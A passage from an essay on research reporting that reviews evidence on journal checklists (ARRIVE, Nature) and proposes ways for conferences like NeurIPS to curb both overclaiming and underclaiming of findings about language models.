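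| Discussed the study's limitations | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Discussed whether findings apply to other species or systems | 77.7% | 77.9% |

Only the description of how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, showed a statistically significant improvement. That item is also easy to fix by adding a sentence or two. The last two rows are the closest to scope, and the checklist made almost no difference to either.

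The request also delayed papers, which spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Hair and colleagues conclude that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect if nobody checks compliance.

#### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring a checklist for research in the life sciences. Authors completed it while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and also looked at papers on similar subjects in other journals. The main measure was whether papers on animals reported four things: random assignment, blinding, the calculation of the sample size, and any exclusions. (Blinding means that researchers don't know which animals received which treatment.)

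| Papers reporting all four | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 0 of 203 | 31 of 189 (16.4%) |
| Other journals | 1 of 164 (0.6%) | 1 of 189 (0.5%) |

The study wasn't randomized, but the lack of change in other journals makes it unlikely that reporting was improving everywhere. Still, 16.4% is far below the researchers' target of 80%.

Much of the improvement came from authors stating what they had not done. A paper met the standard for blinding if its authors stated that they had not used it. The share of papers reporting blinding rose from 4.0% to 22.8%. Among the remaining papers, the share that mentioned blinding without reporting its use rose from 1.6% to 55.3%. Such statements help readers but don't improve the experiments. A scope checklist might similarly produce many sentences like "We did not test other model families" and few broader tests.

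*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared Nature with Cell and also linked the checklist to better reporting, but neither journal's reporting of the animals' sex changed significantly between 2013 and 2015. According to *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, Nature's reporting of sex still wasn't consistent in 2025, although authors had to answer a question about it in a reporting summary.

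Instructions may have even less effect without a form. After the Journal of Neurophysiology tightened its advice to authors, *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that several poor practices were at least as common as before.

#### How far this carries over to conferences

These studies cover biomedical journals, mostly from about ten years ago, and they mainly measured facts about methods. Scope is harder to judge, and authors may not want to see that their claims are too broad. So a checklist on scope would probably have a smaller effect than one on methods if organisers ran it the same way.

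As in the ARRIVE trial, authors complete the NeurIPS checklist when they submit, and nobody has to verify each answer. The difference is that NeurIPS shows the answers to reviewers and publishes them with accepted papers. The Nature checklist was better timed, because it reached authors when they were already revising papers that had a good chance of publication. The nearest equivalent at a conference is the period between acceptance and the final version.

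Organisers could use that period for a single question, such as "Does the broadest sentence in the abstract name a population that the paper justifies?" Area chairs could answer it just for papers whose scope a reviewer had objected to, and approve the new abstracts. This would follow Hair and colleagues' advice to concentrate on a few important items.

A large conference could test the idea by adding the question for one randomly chosen group of papers, then having assessors grade the final abstracts from both groups without knowing which group each paper was in. If half of all abstracts claim too much, organisers would need about 390 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 40%. NeurIPS receives thousands of papers a year and already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so the test would mainly require assessors' time.

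### The opposite error

Reviewers who look only for exaggeration can push authors to understate their results. Samuel Bowman, who works on natural language processing, argued in a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, that researchers often understate what language systems can do, partly in reaction to hype. He thinks understatement damages the field's credibility, which makes it harder for researchers to be heard when they warn about present harms such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thinks it leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

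One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which researchers made question-answering systems fail by adding a distracting sentence to a text. The finding was sound, but later papers cited it as if it described current systems, which the study had not tested and which handled such sentences much better.

A claim can therefore be too broad and still understate what models can do. For example, "Language models agree with users' mistakes" implies that no model reliably corrects people. A reviewer who thinks of overclaiming only as boasting might accept this sentence because it criticises the technology. The four steps work equally well for claims of success and failure.

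Authors can also limit a claim too much. Suppose a team tests one model from each of fourteen unrelated families, finds the same fault in all of them, and writes only that "these fourteen models" have it. The sentence is accurate, but a developer with a fifteenth model might wrongly conclude that they needn't worry about the fault. A reviewer should ask the team for a broader claim, or at least to say what they expect in other models.

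| Sentence | Problem | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot do long multiplication. (The authors tested two small models from 2024, without tools.) | Understates what larger or newer models can do | Two small models from 2024 failed at long multiplication without tools. We expect the same of models of similar size and training, but not of models that can use a calculator. |
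| These fourteen models have the fault. | Understates how far the finding probably reaches | All fourteen models have the fault. We expect it in other models trained in the same way, because the training rewards it. |

Both corrections include a target population and a reason or an exception. Stating the population keeps readers from applying the result to every model, and the prediction about that population keeps them from dismissing the result as a peculiarity of the sample. Claims of failure especially need a date, because a newer model may succeed where the tested ones failed.

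Some venues already have rules that discourage both exaggeration and excessive modesty. Psychological Science expects authors to make a "compelling but well-calibrated case" for the importance of their work. If a paper's main contribution is a negative result, NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) require authors to go beyond reporting that an experiment didn't work and to support the result with deeper analysis, such as a proof or careful experiments guided by a possible explanation. Explaining why a model failed also helps reviewers judge which other models should fail in the same way.
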